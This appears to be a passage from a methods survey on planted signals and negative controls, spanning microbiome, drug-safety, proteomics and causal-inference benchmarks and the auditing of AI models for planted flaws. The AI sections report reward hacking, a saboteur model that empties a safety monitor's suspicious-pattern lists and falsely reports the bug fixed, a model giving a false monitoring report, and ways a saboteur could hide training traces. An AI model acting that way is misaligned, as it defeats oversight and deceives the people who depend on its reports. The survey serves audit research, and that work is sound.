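1. Take real samples from healthy adults and split them at random into two groups.
2. Pick 10% of the species at random.
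3. Multiply the counts of these species in one group by a constant, for example 2.
4. Exchange some of the non-zero counts in one group for zeros in the other, so that the species occurs in more people in one of the groups.

The fourth step is there because multiplying zero still gives zero, so multiplication can't make an absent species appear in a healthy person's sample. *Fusobacterium nucleatum*, a well-known marker of bowel cancer, is only moderately more abundant in patients, but a much larger share of patients than of healthy people carry it. A test that only multiplied counts would leave out this kind of difference.

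The classifier could not distinguish the new samples from real ones. This is good evidence that the background is realistic but weaker evidence that the effect is, because 90% of the species have no implanted signal. Wirbel and colleagues checked the effect separately against five studies of bowel cancer and five of Crohn's disease. Multiplying by less than 10 gave the most realistic differences.

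They then compared 19 methods. Only a few kept false discoveries close to the intended 5% while remaining fairly sensitive. Most of these were classical methods, such as the t-test and linear regression, that were not designed for bacterial data. In the most extreme case, 80% of the species flagged by a method designed for this kind of data were false discoveries.

Simulations based on the negative binomial distribution, a common model for read counts, gave almost the opposite ranking. They favoured two specialised packages, ZicoSeq and metagenomeSeq, and their results differed from those of nearly all the other simulations and data sets. Four of the methods with the worst overall record assume this distribution or a related one that earlier simulations had also used.

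The implanted signal was still a simplification. By default, Wirbel and colleagues alternated which group received the increases, to keep the total counts in the two groups similar. When they put all the increases into one group, the false discovery rate of every method rose as the effects grew. A sequencer produces a limited number of reads per sample, so if some species increase, the others seem to decrease. The two methods least affected, ANCOM and ALDEx2, had been among the least sensitive in the main comparison. As with the Golden Spike data in section 3, the ranking of methods depends partly on whether the inserted changes balance.

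Wirbel and colleagues also tested the effect of confounding. They implanted a second signal to imitate a drug's effect on other species, and made the drug more common in the disease group. When the association between disease and drug was moderate, methods that ignored the drug had a false discovery rate of about 40%. Adjusting for the drug generally brought the rate back under control. In real data on type 2 diabetes, the drug metformin explained slightly less than half of the apparent links between species and the disease.

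### The activation difference lens

In the share-price and bacteria tests, simple signals hid the weaknesses of some methods. A planted flaw in an AI model can be too simple in another way, because researchers often plant it by training the model on thousands of examples about a single subject. Minder, Dumas and colleagues found in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) that such training changes a model's internal activity even when it processes unrelated text.

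A language model processes text in tokens, passing them through a stack of layers. At each layer, it represents every token as a long list of numbers, called activations. The activation difference lens compares these numbers in the fine-tuned model and the original:

1. Run 10,000 passages of ordinary web text through both models and record the activations for the first five tokens, at the middle layer.
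2. Subtract the original model's activations from the fine-tuned model's, and average the differences over all the passages, separately for each of the five positions. The passages cover all sorts of subjects, so what remains is a shift that the fine-tuned model makes whatever it is processing.
3. Translate the average difference into words. One way is the logit lens from section 5. Another is Patchscope, which inserts the difference into a prompt where every word appears twice and records which word the model produces next.
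4. Add a multiple of the difference to the fine-tuned model's activations while it answers 20 unrelated requests. An automatic search finds the largest multiple that still gives coherent text.
5. Give the words and the altered answers to an AI agent, which may also question both models, and have it describe what the fine-tuning was for.

One request was for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist. When the difference was added, a model that had learned to give risky financial advice responded by pitching high-growth stocks.

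Minder and colleagues tried the lens on 33 fine-tuned models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. Twenty had learned false facts from invented documents, six gave bad advice, six played a game in which they hid a secret word, and one had developed a preference for cats from training on lists of numbers. Another language model graded the agent's descriptions from 1 to 5. A grade of 2 meant the agent had identified the broad objective, and grades of 4 and 5 required specific details.

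| Agent | Prompts it could send to the models | Broad objective identified | Grade of at least 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the lens | 5 | 91% | 30% |
| With the lens | 0 | 82% | 24% |
| Black-box only | 50 | 39% | 1% |

The 91% is less impressive than it sounds, because a grade of 2 could be easy to get. For a model with false beliefs about baking, an agent could get a 2 just by finding out that the training had been about baking. The comparison with the black-box agent is still fair, since both agents were graded by the same rules and the black-box agent could send ten times as many prompts.

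The lens revealed little or nothing about models that had gone through broad training, such as the training that turns a text predictor into a chat assistant. But it still worked when Minder and colleagues compared a planted model with its predecessor from before chat training. Although the difference included everything the model had learned about being an assistant, the agent could still identify the small final round of training on one subject. A tool could therefore do very well on planted models by detecting a trace that a flaw from ordinary training might not leave.

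### Why the trace appears

If every training document is about baking, the model can predict all of them slightly better by always leaning towards baking. Minder and colleagues tested this explanation by removing the shift. While the fine-tuned model processed text, they replaced the part of its activations that lay along the average difference with the corresponding part from the original model. All three models they tested became worse at predicting the fine-tuning documents. Two of them became better at predicting ordinary text, as expected if the shift is a form of overfitting. The third, a Gemma model, became slightly worse, but it was also sensitive to other similar replacements.

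The explanation suggests mixing in text about other subjects as a remedy. Minder and colleagues kept 40,000 invented documents and added up to 80,000 passages of web text. Adding one passage for every ten documents weakened the trace substantially. With equal amounts of both, no agent had an average grade above 2.

But mixing can also weaken the planted belief. In Llama 3.2 1B, the trace fell to the baseline with only one web passage for every ten documents, but the model learned the false facts less well. The trade-off was smaller in the other two models.

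### Seven ways to plant the same habit

Szablewski and colleagues compared training methods using the models from section 6, whose different versions show the same habit about equally often. The models are copies of OLMo 2 1B and Gemma 3 1B with one of three habits: repeating false facts about cakes, favouring Italian food, or bringing up submarines in military conversations. The first version of the study, from July 2026, covered 54 models, and the revised version covers 61.

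Szablewski and colleagues planted each habit in seven ways. Six used one of three kinds of training material (transcripts, invented documents, or pairs of preferred and rejected responses), either alone or with an equal amount of unrelated text. The seventh planted the habit during the model's ordinary post-training, the stage in which developers turn a text predictor into an assistant.

They tried to read the habits with the logit lens, a variant called the Jacobian lens, steering, and activation oracles. An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. A language model that had not been told the habit interpreted the output from steering and from the oracles.

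How easy a habit was to read depended on how the researchers had planted it, even when it appeared about equally often. But the training methods had no consistent ranking. A method that made the Italian-food habit easy to read might make the submarine habit hard to read, and switching from OLMo to Gemma sometimes changed the order too. When Szablewski and colleagues generated new training data for the submarine habit, the resulting models were harder to read, although the habit was just as frequent.

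These differences are probably not accidents of individual training runs. Shuffling the training data and repeating the runs changed the results very little, although Szablewski and colleagues could check this only for the cake facts, which were hard to read anyway. They call this a lottery because each planted model is one draw from the many possible ways to build it, and they advise against relying on any single model for conclusions.

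### Does mixing help?

Mixing in unrelated text did not reliably make the habits harder to read. In eight comparisons with activation oracles on OLMo models, the habit became clearly harder to read in two, clearly easier in two, and stayed about the same in four. Too little mixing can't explain the disagreement with Minder and colleagues, because the mix contained as much unrelated text as habit-related text.

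Szablewski and colleagues matched the rates, which may explain part of the difference between the two studies' results. Minder and colleagues added web text, which sometimes weakened learning, and didn't compensate for this, so some of the traces may have faded because the beliefs themselves were weaker. But weaker beliefs can't fully explain the fading, because two of Minder's three models lost much of the trace while largely keeping the false facts.

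The studies also measured different things. Minder and colleagues mixed text only into training on invented documents and read the average difference in activations directly. The eight comparisons include transcripts and preference pairs, and a trained oracle does the reading. With the logit lens, which is closer to Minder's method, mixed models did tend to be somewhat harder to read, but many of those results were too weak to distinguish from noise. Szablewski and colleagues also later found that one of the text collections they had mixed in contained many duplicates. Mixing may well weaken the trace that Minder and colleagues found, but a tester can't assume that a mixed model is a harder test for every tool.

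### Planting a habit during ordinary post-training

OLMo's developers have published its training data, so Szablewski and colleagues could introduce the habit by rewriting some preference pairs or adding new ones, then repeating the part of post-training that uses them. The changed pairs made up less than 2.5% of the data, and the model had no separate round of training on the habit.

If Minder and colleagues are right about the cause of the trace, this should weaken it. More than 97% of the examples have nothing to do with submarines, so a model that always leaned towards submarines would do worse on most of them. The results mostly fit this explanation. With activation oracles and steering, these models were the hardest or second hardest to read for essentially every habit. The logit lens gave one exception, the Italian-food habit.

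Szablewski and colleagues also tried distillation, a method that takes fewer resources, in which a model with the habit writes responses and another model learns from them. The table shows how often activation oracles led to the right habit being identified, averaged over habits.

| How the model acquired the habit | Habit identified |
|---|---|
| All seven methods, on average | 41.1% |
| Ordinary post-training | 10.8% |
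| Distillation, on average | 16.3% |
| Distillation from models trained separately on preference pairs | 6.0% |
| Distillation from models given the habit in ordinary post-training | 4.8% |

One possible reason is that the second model only encounters the habit in the first model's normal writing style, without the oddities of specially written training data.

A planted flaw can be hard to read and still be unrealistic. Nobody knows how readable a real hidden objective would be, so the 4.8% could be as far from the truth as the 41.1%. The post-training experiment is more likely to be realistic, because the model learns the habit in the same way as its other preferences. But it covers only one stage of training, two very small models and three harmless habits. Szablewski and colleagues expect that habits from earlier stages would be even harder to find.

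The best results in their study also generally required comparing the model containing the planted flaw with the original. An auditor of a commercial model may not have a version known to be free of the flaw.

### Worst-case, natural and constructed models

How realistic a planted flaw needs to be depends on what the test is for. The post *Three types of model organism* divides them by purpose:

| Kind | Purpose | Example |
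|---|---|---|
| Worst-case | Make a safety problem as hard as possible, to test methods against it | A model that hides an ability unless the prompt contains a password |
| Natural | Show how a flaw could arise in realistic training | Rewarding a model when its written reasoning looks good to a monitor, and observing the effect |
| Constructed | Build the feared kind of AI directly, to learn how it behaves | A model deliberately trained to scheme |

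A constructed model should behave like a real one, but it doesn't have to be hard to catch. A worst-case model only has to be harder to deal with than a real one. Some readers found the two hard to tell apart because researchers can use both to test audits.

*Three types of model organism* classifies AuditBench as a collection of worst-case models, which are built in the hope that a method that works on them will also work on real ones. One commenter objected to relying on this hope, arguing that model organisms can show that a kind of failure exists but never that it doesn't. The author replied that researchers need good reasons to believe the planted problem is harder than the real one.

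Training AuditBench's models not to confess can make them a worst case for an auditor who relies on questions, but white-box tools may find their planted flaws more easily than real ones. Minder and colleagues found that narrow training can leave traces in a model's activations, and a real flaw might not leave such traces.

The post's example of a natural flaw, emergent misalignment, has a similar complication. It occurs when a model trained on one kind of bad material, such as harmful medical advice, starts to behave badly in general. The flaw is natural in that nobody trains the general bad behaviour directly, but the training material is as narrow as any in this section. Six of the models that Minder and colleagues examined were of this kind, and in three of them the agent detected the bad training data or odd behaviour from the lens alone.

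### Flaws that arise from reward hacking

Reward hacking is a more natural source of flawed models. A model hacks its reward if it gets a high score in reinforcement learning without doing the task as intended, for instance by tampering with the tests that check its code. *Natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking in production RL*, by Evan Hubinger and colleagues (2025), describes wider misbehaviour emerging from such hacking. The flaw develops while the model learns to do well on tasks similar to those that companies use, rather than through training to match a description that the researchers wrote.

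*Shallow Beliefs* (2026) reports the same pattern. Misalignment rose clearly when models began to hack their rewards, but not in training runs where the model never learned to hack. An auditor could use both kinds of run as test material, because they come from similar training but differ in whether the flaw developed.

Researchers also have some control over whether learning to hack makes a model more broadly misaligned. In inoculation prompting, the training instructions present hacking as acceptable. Models trained this way still hacked, but they scored about the same on misalignment tests as models that had never learned to hack. A tester could therefore compare two models that both hack, only one of which has become more broadly misaligned.

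The disadvantage is that the right answer is less certain. Sheshadri and colleagues could look up which behaviour they had planted, but a researcher whose model developed a flaw on its own must first find out what the flaw is, using some of the same methods that the audit is supposed to test. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) warns that common interventions can hide emergent misalignment behind triggers in the context, so a model that looks sound in ordinary tests may not be. Researchers also can't easily set the size of such a flaw. LaLonde's job-training experiment had the same drawbacks compared with injected returns.

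### When an unnatural signal is the right test

An artificial signal is still better for finding out why a method fails. Boehmer and colleagues ran one version of their experiment without extra variance, then raised the variance in steps while keeping everything else the same, so they could attribute the false alarms to the variance. In a collection of real takeovers, the size of the effect, its variance and the correlation between companies would all have changed at once.

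Simple signals are also useful for ruling methods out. If a tool can't find a flaw that is strong, frequent and easy to read, there is little reason to expect it to find a subtle one. This only works if the planted flaw is easier for that tool to find than a real one. AuditBench models, for example, are trained not to confess, so failing to get a confession from one does not show that asking would fail on a model without that training.

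For some threats, narrow fine-tuning is realistic. Someone who wanted to give a downloadable model a secret loyalty to a country might well train it the way AuditBench trained its models. The traces that Minder and colleagues found would then be real evidence of tampering, and a tool that detects them would be useful even if it missed every flaw from ordinary training. A careful saboteur could try to remove the traces by mixing other text into the training data or by distilling the model, so a test of such a tool should include models made in those ways.

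## Untouched controls and false alarms

An auditor who reported a secret loyalty in every model would find every planted loyalty, for a sensitivity of 100%, but the reports would be worthless. Testers therefore also need to run a method on negative controls, which are cases known to contain no effect, and count the false alarms. The uncorrected regression in section 4 would have looked like the best method if it had not been tested on placebo laws.

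### Drugs that should do nothing

Drug-safety researchers use negative controls to measure the errors of a whole study design. In *Interpreting observational studies*, Schuemie, Ryan and colleagues (2014) repeated three published analyses with new data. One was a cohort study that had linked the tuberculosis drug isoniazid to liver injury. The other two had linked a group of antidepressants to bleeding in the upper digestive tract. One of these used a case–control design, which compares people who had a bleed with similar people who did not. The other used a self-controlled design, which compares periods when a person takes the drug with periods when the same person does not. The new estimates for isoniazid and the antidepressant sertraline were similar to the published ones and highly significant.

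The researchers then looked for drugs that do not cause these two conditions. They began with every drug that had an active US product label. They kept a drug only if its label did not mention the condition or anything related, a reference book on drug-induced disease did not list it as a cause, and a manual search found no study showing that it caused the condition. This left 34 drugs with enough data for liver injury and 46 for bleeding. The same three designs should have found a significant effect for about 5% of them.

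| Design | Significant controls | Average error | Spread of errors | Significant after calibration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cohort | 17 of 34 | −0.05 | 0.54 | 2 of 34 |
| Case–control | 33 of 46 | 0.90 | 0.35 | 5 of 46 |
| Self-controlled | 33 of 46 | 0.79 | 0.28 | 3 of 46 |

The errors are on a logarithmic scale, so an average of 0.90 means that in the case–control study, a drug with no effect typically seemed to multiply the odds of a bleed by about 2.5. The cohort study had almost no error on average, but it made some harmless drugs look dangerous and others look protective.

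Schuemie and colleagues use these errors to correct the p-value for the drug of interest, a procedure called empirical calibration:

1. Run the study on every negative control and take the logarithm of each estimated ratio. The true value is zero in each case.
2. Fit a normal distribution to the results, allowing for the random error in each one. Call its average m and its standard deviation s.
3. Run the study on the drug of interest and compare its estimate with that distribution instead of with zero.

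calibrated ratio = (log estimate − m) ÷ √(s² + standard error²)

An ordinary p-value comes from the same formula with m and s set to zero. Isoniazid had an odds ratio of 4.0, whose logarithm is 1.39, and a standard error of about 0.20. The calibrated ratio is 1.44 ÷ 0.58, or 2.5, which gives a p-value of 0.01, so isoniazid still stands out from the harmless drugs. Sertraline had an odds ratio of 2.2 in the case–control study, slightly less than the typical harmless drug. Calibration raised its p-value from below 0.001 to 0.71.

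For the last column of the table, the researchers calibrated each control using only the other controls, so a drug's own result never affected its calibration.

A larger database does not solve the problem, because it reduces the standard error but not s. In the cohort study *Psychological stress documentation and subsequent risk of chronic inflammatory skin diseases*, the typical systematic error was only about 6%, yet 10 of the 22 negative controls were significant at a strict threshold of 0.00625. After calibration, none of the controls were significant, and neither were any of the eight skin diseases under study.

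Schuemie and colleagues also estimated how calibration would change the medical literature. Of the effect estimates they extracted from the abstracts of 4,970 papers, 82% were significant. If every study had errors averaging zero with a spread of 0.25, only 38% would remain significant. Nobody measured the actual errors in those papers, and the researchers warn that each database needs its own calibration. But 0.25 is smaller than the spread they found in each of their three designs.

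A negative control also has to be open to the same kinds of bias as the real question. In a study of diet and disease, another food may be a good control. The last digit of a person's postcode certainly causes no disease, but it is a bad control because a person's health and habits don't affect it. A method could pass a test with that control and still give badly biased results for any food.

### Extra cases of ingrowing nails

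Negative controls measure a method's errors only where the true effect is zero. Medicine has few known effects of other sizes, their exact sizes are uncertain, and doctors who know that a drug causes a problem take steps to prevent it.

Schuemie, Hripcsak and colleagues (2018), in *Empirical confidence interval calibration for population-level effect estimation studies*, made positive controls out of negative ones. They were comparing two blood thinners, dabigatran and warfarin, neither of which causes ingrowing nails. For the patients on dabigatran, they added as many simulated cases of ingrowing nails as there were real ones, which doubled the risk and raised the true ratio from 1 to 2. They also made versions with ratios of 1.5 and 4.

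A model first predicted each patient's risk from thousands of recorded facts, such as sex and earlier fungal nail infections. Patients with a higher predicted risk were then more likely to receive one of the extra simulated cases, so the recorded confounding stayed in place.

The researchers repeated four published studies in this way, with about 50 negative controls each. The table shows the coverage of the 95% confidence intervals before and after calibration.

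| Study | No effect | Ratio of 1.5 | Ratio of 2 | Ratio of 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blood thinners, no adjustment | 47% → 98% | 41% → 98% | 37% → 98% | 22% → 98% |
| Blood thinners, matched on propensity score | 88% → 94% | 88% → 96% | 88% → 96% | 84% → 96% |
| Antidepressants, case–control | 30% → 96% | 12% → 94% | 12% → 100% | 6% → 91% |
| Antidepressants, self-controlled | 60% → 92% | 50% → 94% | 62% → 94% | 38% → 94% |

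Before calibration, coverage was lowest for the largest effect in all four studies, so testing only cases with no true effect would have made the intervals look better than they were. For ingrowing nails, the unadjusted study estimated true ratios of 1, 1.5, 2 and 4 as 0.89, 1.33, 1.75 and 3.30.

Calibration restores a poor study's coverage mostly by widening its intervals. The intervals for the unadjusted comparison of blood thinners ended up very wide, while those for the matched comparison hardly changed. Calibrated intervals keep readers from trusting the poor study too much, but they don't make it more informative.

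The positive controls are less realistic than the negative ones because their simulated cases depend only on what the records contain, whereas real ingrowing nails depend on all their causes, recorded or not. Schuemie and colleagues acknowledge that calibration could therefore underestimate the true error, but they prefer an imperfect estimate to none.

### The dispute over exchangeability

Gruber and Tchetgen Tchetgen (2016), in *Limitations of empirical calibration of p-values using observational data*, objected that the method assumes something nobody can properly check, that the error for the drug of interest comes from the normal distribution fitted to the controls. In their simulations, mild violations of this assumption led to too few false alarms, and severe violations led to too many. They also found that calibration can make a study much more likely to miss a real effect. They called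 routine use of calibration premature and recommended that researchers describe random and systematic error separately.

In one of their examples, doctors may prescribe a newly marketed drug differently from the older drugs that serve as controls, so estimates for the controls could be badly biased even when the estimate for the new drug is not.

Schuemie, Hripcsak and colleagues replied in *Robust empirical calibration of p-values using observational data* that the simulations were unrealistic. In one simulation, the negative controls had an average odds ratio of 3, with little variation, while the drugs of interest had only a small bias. They argued that no sensible researcher would continue a study after seeing such controls. In real data the errors vary much more. When they compared two painkillers without any adjustment, the estimates for some negative controls were far too high and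 others far too low. The error for the drug of interest probably falls within such a wide spread.

They accepted the point about missed effects, which they had made themselves in 2014. In the unadjusted painkiller study, no estimate between 0.6 and 2.1 could become significant after calibration, however many patients the study had. They blamed this on the study design, not the calibration. When they matched the patients on the propensity score, most of the bias disappeared and calibration changed little. Someone who worries more about missing a danger than about false alarms can raise the threshold for the calibrated p-value and still know roughly how many false alarms to expect.

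The reply is convincing about missed effects, since an uncalibrated p-value from a biased study only seems more sensitive. It is less convincing about the assumption, because leaving out one control at a time shows only that the controls resemble one another. Schuemie and colleagues concede that they have no evidence for drugs outside the set.

How much calibration helps depends on the choice of negative controls. *Assessing the effectiveness of empirical calibration under different bias scenarios* reports simulations in which an unrecorded factor reduced the coverage of the confidence intervals to 31%. Calibration raised coverage to 79% or 91% with suitable controls, depending on the set-up, but only to 36% with unsuitable ones. In another scenario, where an interaction between covariates was missing but there was little to correct, calibration lowered coverage from 96% to 87%.

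### Traps in the database

Protein researchers can hide negative controls inside a single analysis. They cut the proteins in a sample into short pieces called peptides, and a mass spectrometer measures the masses of the peptides' fragments. Software then looks for the best match in a database of known peptides. Some matches are wrong, so the software also estimates its own false discovery rate, usually by adding decoys, which are sequences known to be false, and counting how often they are matched. Feng, Li and colleagues (2017) point out in *Using the entrapment sequence method as a standard to evaluate key steps* that decoys give an estimate for the data set but cannot directly reveal which or how many of the accepted matches to real sequences are wrong.

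To check the software's estimate, a tester can add to the database genuine sequences that cannot be in the sample, without labeling them for the software. This is called entrapment. *ProjDIA*, for example, describes a search of a human cell sample against a database that also contained peptides from yeast and the bacterium *E. coli*. Any yeast peptide that the software accepts is a mistake.

The traps catch only some of the mistakes, because a wrong match can just as well land on a human peptide, where nobody can see that it is wrong. The estimate therefore has to allow for the size of the trap:

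estimated false share = E × (1 + 1/r) ÷ (T + E)

Here E is the number of accepted trap peptides, T is the number of accepted human peptides, and r is the ratio of trap to human sequences in the database. Suppose the software accepts 10,000 peptides, estimates a false discovery rate of 1%, and 100 of the accepted peptides are traps. If the database has as many trap sequences as human ones, there are probably another 100 wrong matches among the human peptides, so the true rate is about 2%. Counting only the trap peptides would give 1% and seem to confirm the software's estimate.

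Wen, Freestone and colleagues (2025), in *Assessment of false discovery rate control in tandem mass spectrometry analysis*, found three methods in common use for checking the false discovery rates that software reports. One is invalid. Another gives only a lower bound, so it can show that a program makes too many errors but can't show that it makes few enough. The third is valid but has too little statistical power. Many of the programs are also closed-source and poorly documented. As a result, researchers know little about whether the reported rates are correct, especially for data-independent acquisition, a newer technique.

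So testers can include negative controls and still draw the wrong conclusion from them. In the example above, the count of 100 was correct, and the mistake was to treat it as the total.

### Three saboteurs and two benign models

Anthropic published an equivalent test for alignment audits in January 2026. The company audits new Claude models before releasing them, partly to make sure they would not sabotage its research. *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman et al., 2026) tested a lighter version of this audit on five models, two of them benign.

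All five came from a version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 with knowledge of Anthropic's internal code. This version was one of the benign models. The other benign model had additional training on documents based on Claude's constitution, in which Anthropic sets out how Claude should behave.

To make the saboteurs, the researchers instructed a model to sabotage work at Anthropic and let it plan in a private scratchpad. They then deleted the instruction and the plan, and fine-tuned each saboteur on the rest of the conversation. The instruction was to do as much damage as possible for one saboteur and to be subtle for the other two. The researchers also trained one of the subtle saboteurs on invented documents in which Claude turns against Anthropic after observing unethical conduct. They call all three "overt" because none was trained to evade an audit.

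Petri, the auditing agent from section 5, produced about 2,100 transcripts from about 700 instructions. It scored and summarised them, and wrote an overall report on each model. Samuel Bowman had two hours to decide which models were saboteurs, the same job he does in Anthropic's real audits.

Bowman identified all five correctly, putting the probability of sabotage above 97% for each saboteur and below 50% for each benign model. In one of the incriminating transcripts, an engineer asks the most destructive model to repair a safety monitor that keeps running out of memory. The model empties the monitor's lists of suspicious patterns and reports that the problem is fixed.

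Petri's reports and average scores revealed only this most destructive saboteur. For the other two, the summaries of individual transcripts almost always described the sabotage correctly, but the overall reports did not mention it and the average scores were no higher than those of the benign models. The few clear cases were easy to miss among thousands of transcripts, many of which showed more general misbehaviour. Bowman found them by reading the transcripts with the highest scores, including scores for bizarre behaviour.

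### Why it mattered that the benign models misbehaved

Both benign models misbehaved more than the version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 that Anthropic released. In one transcript, a benign model that was supposed to monitor another AI system gave a clearly false and misleading report. For these reasons, Bowman did not rule out sabotage in either model and would have followed up on the warning signs in a real audit.

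If Treutlein and colleagues had used the released model as their clean case, the test would have been trivial. All three saboteurs scored much higher than the released model, so Petri alone could have caught them. But the two benign models also scored higher, so a cut-off that separated the saboteurs from the released model could have flagged both of them, because it would have detected the effects of additional fine-tuning rather than sabotage.

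The released Claude would have been a poor control because it lacks not only the flaw but also everything else that could set off an alarm. A useful clean model has to go through the same kind of training as the flawed ones, with only the flaw left out, because that training can do a lot of unrelated damage (Section 6).

The choice of measure also affects false alarms. In a separate check, the researchers had a language model look for flaws in the models' work that might be subtle sabotage. It found such flaws in the benign models' work too, since honest mistakes can look the same. When it looked only for clear signs of sabotage, such as destruction that no mistake could explain, it never flagged a benign model. But this stricter standard would miss a saboteur that makes only plausible mistakes. Treutlein and colleagues expect their audit to struggle with such a saboteur.

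Five models is also a very small sample. A method that wrongly flagged 77% of benign models would still clear both benign models about 5% of the time, and one that caught only 37% of saboteurs would catch all three about as often. The result is good evidence that a person with Petri's transcripts can recognise an overt saboteur, but it leaves the false-alarm rate almost unknown.

### Ten guesses and no way to pass

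None of AuditBench's audit targets is a clean model. Sheshadri and colleagues used the original Llama only to check that the training had worked. The 2025 auditing game and Pando had no clean models either.

Adding the original Llama to AuditBench would not be enough to measure a false-alarm rate, because the scoring rule does not allow for a clean model. The investigator agent must always submit ten guesses, and on a clean model all ten would be false alarms. Testers would also have to tell the agent that some models are clean and let it answer that it found nothing.

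Allowing ten guesses also makes success easier. If each guess independently had a 5% chance of being right, at least one of the ten would be right about 40% of the time. Real guesses are neither random nor independent, so this is not an estimate for AuditBench. But an agent could do fairly well by always listing common chatbot faults, such as flattery, agreeing with users who are wrong, and self-promotion. All three are among the 14 planted behaviours.

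Testers could measure this effect without training new models by scoring the agent's ten guesses about one model against the behaviour planted in another. Any success would be due to luck, stock answers or a lenient judge. This test is much like a placebo law, because the data are real and only the answer used for scoring is wrong.

There are good reasons to allow several guesses. Sheshadri and colleagues found that checking a suspicion is easier than coming up with the right one, so a list of ten leads can be useful to a person who follows them up. The rule is also reasonable for comparing tools, because it is the same for all of them. But a 58% success rate is not the chance that an auditor would correctly conclude that a model has a particular flaw, because a successful list can contain nine wrong accusations.

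Deciding what counts as clean is also difficult. Sheshadri and colleagues did not remove Llama's existing faults before training it, so an agent might report a real problem and get no credit. If the target were the original Llama, the same report would count as a false alarm. Drug-safety researchers also have controls that turn out not to be clean, and Zhang (2025), in *The Fine Art of Tolerance*, looks at how to calibrate p-values when only some controls are valid. Audit testers could define an alarm narrowly, for instance as a claim that somebody planted a secret loyalty, so that reports of ordinary faults do not count.

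### What an alarm is worth

The false-alarm rate matters so much because serious flaws may be rare. Suppose 5% of models have a hidden objective, and an audit flags 80% of those and 10% of sound models. Of 1,000 models, 50 would be flawed and 950 sound. The table shows the results of auditing all 1,000, and how they would change if the audit caught only 30% of the flawed models.

| Sensitivity | Result | Flawed models | Sound models | Share that are flawed |
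|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | Alarm | 40 | 95 | 30% |
| | No alarm | 10 | 855 | 1.2% |
| 30% | Alarm | 15 | 95 | 14% |
| | No alarm | 35 | 855 | 3.9% |

With a sensitivity of 80%, about 70% of the alarms are false. An alarm is still a good reason to investigate, since it raises the probability of a flaw from 5% to 30%. If a second method with the same two rates also raised an alarm, and its mistakes were independent of the first method's, the probability would rise to 77%. But two methods that both react to the side effects of fine-tuning would tend to make the same mistakes, so the second alarm would add little evidence.

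If the sensitivity really is 80%, a clean result lowers the probability from 5% to 1.2%. If testers measured that 80% on planted flaws that were too easy to find, and the audit catches only 30% of real flaws, a clean result lowers it only to 3.9%. The company would then have learned almost nothing from the audit, although the report would look the same.

If 5% of models are flawed and an audit catches 80% of them, cutting the false-alarm rate from 10% to 1% would raise the share of flagged models that are really flawed from 30% to 81%. But testers need 29 clean models without a single false alarm just to show, at the usual 95% confidence level, that the rate is below 10%. Schuemie and colleagues similarly suggest that about 30 negative controls would be enough for most of their calibrations.

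Twenty-nine slightly different fine-tunes of one model would not be enough, because they would share most of their oddities. They would be no more independent than women from the same state in the placebo-law study.

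## Tuning methods to the benchmark

Once researchers publish a test with planted effects, developers use it to improve their methods. Scores then rise partly because the methods get better and partly because they come to suit that particular test, and the scores don't show how much is due to each. A method can get an inflated score without anyone being dishonest. It may assume the same formula that the testers used to create the effect, its developers may have adjusted its settings until it did well on the test cases, or the people comparing the methods may have chosen the cases themselves and reported the ones in which their favourite won.

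### Methods that share the testers' formula

Karim measured the advantage of a shared formula on the catheter cohort, using the Generate Treatment design to avoid problems with overlap. In one version, the outcome formula added up the contributions of the treatment and the covariates, as ordinary outcome regression assumes. In the other, the treatment worked better for some patients than for others and one relationship was curved, neither of which the regression allowed for. The table shows the root mean squared error, a measure of the typical error, for the estimated risk difference.

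| Method | Formula matches the regression | Formula does not match |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome regression (logistic) | 0.013 | 0.028 |
| Augmented weighting (logistic) | 0.018 | 0.019 |
| TMLE with super learner | 0.016 | 0.015 |

Outcome regression went from the most accurate method to the least accurate, although the method had not changed. Karim compares the first version to handing a method the answer key. TMLE could also have used the right formula, because its super learner included the same simple regression, but it had to identify that formula from the data. Both formulas are invented, so neither ranking is correct for real patients. A tester who ran only the first version would still have recommended the wrong method for any cohort that resembles the second.

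Machine-learning researchers have relied heavily on one formula of this kind. It belongs to a benchmark called IHDP, after the Infant Health and Development Program, an experiment that offered specialist child care to premature babies with low birth weight. The benchmark keeps the real covariates of 747 children and generates their outcomes, so testers know the treatment effect for each child. According to Curth, Svensson and colleagues (2021), in *Really Doing Great at Estimating CATE?*, almost every paper at the major machine-learning conferences that proposed a method for estimating such individual effects has used it. The outcomes come from two formulas:

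outcome without treatment = exp(s + a)

outcome with treatment = s − w

Here s is a weighted sum of the child's covariates, and a and w are offsets. In a well-known comparison on this benchmark, the average error was 0.88 for TARNet, a neural network, and 3.8 for the causal forest, a method built from many decision trees. Curth and colleagues wanted to know why the gap was so large.

Part of the answer is that the two methods rely on different assumptions. The causal forest estimates the treatment effect directly, which helps when the effect follows a simpler pattern than the outcomes. In this benchmark, the effect is the difference between a straight line and an exponential curve, so it is no simpler than the outcomes. TARNet predicts the two outcomes from a shared summary of the covariates, which suits this benchmark because both outcome formulas depend on the same sum s. Forests also predict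 by averaging similar children, which works badly at the steep end of an exponential curve.

The scoring widened the gap because a few extreme data sets dominate the average error. The benchmark consists of many data sets with randomly drawn weights, and in 100 of them the standard deviation of the true effects ranged from 0.04 to 51.51. The extreme data sets are also the least realistic, because in them the child care does some children enormous harm. In the data sets where the true effects varied little, the forests did better than the neural networks.

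Curth and colleagues then added the outcome without treatment to the second formula, which reduced the effect to s − w. Almost all the rankings reversed, and the causal forest did best throughout.

The IHDP benchmark's formulas were one of several sets in a study that mainly compared estimates of an average effect, and other researchers later made them the standard test for individual effects. Nobody rigged the benchmark, but it still influences which methods people develop. In IHDP, every covariate that affects the outcome also changes the treatment effect, so a method that tries to separate covariates that change the treatment effect from those that affect only the outcome has no difference to detect and scores badly. Conferences expect good results on standard benchmarks, so researchers have little reason to work on such methods, although doctors would find the distinction useful.

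### Practising on the spike-in data

Affycomp, the public comparison of microarray methods in section 3, gave developers a chance to adjust their methods' settings. Irizarry and colleagues set it up in summer 2003. Developers could run a new method on the Latin-square data, submit the results to a website and see how the method scored. The scoring software was also available as a package, so they could try as many versions as they liked in private. The 50 or more methods they submitted may therefore be a small fraction of the versions they tried.

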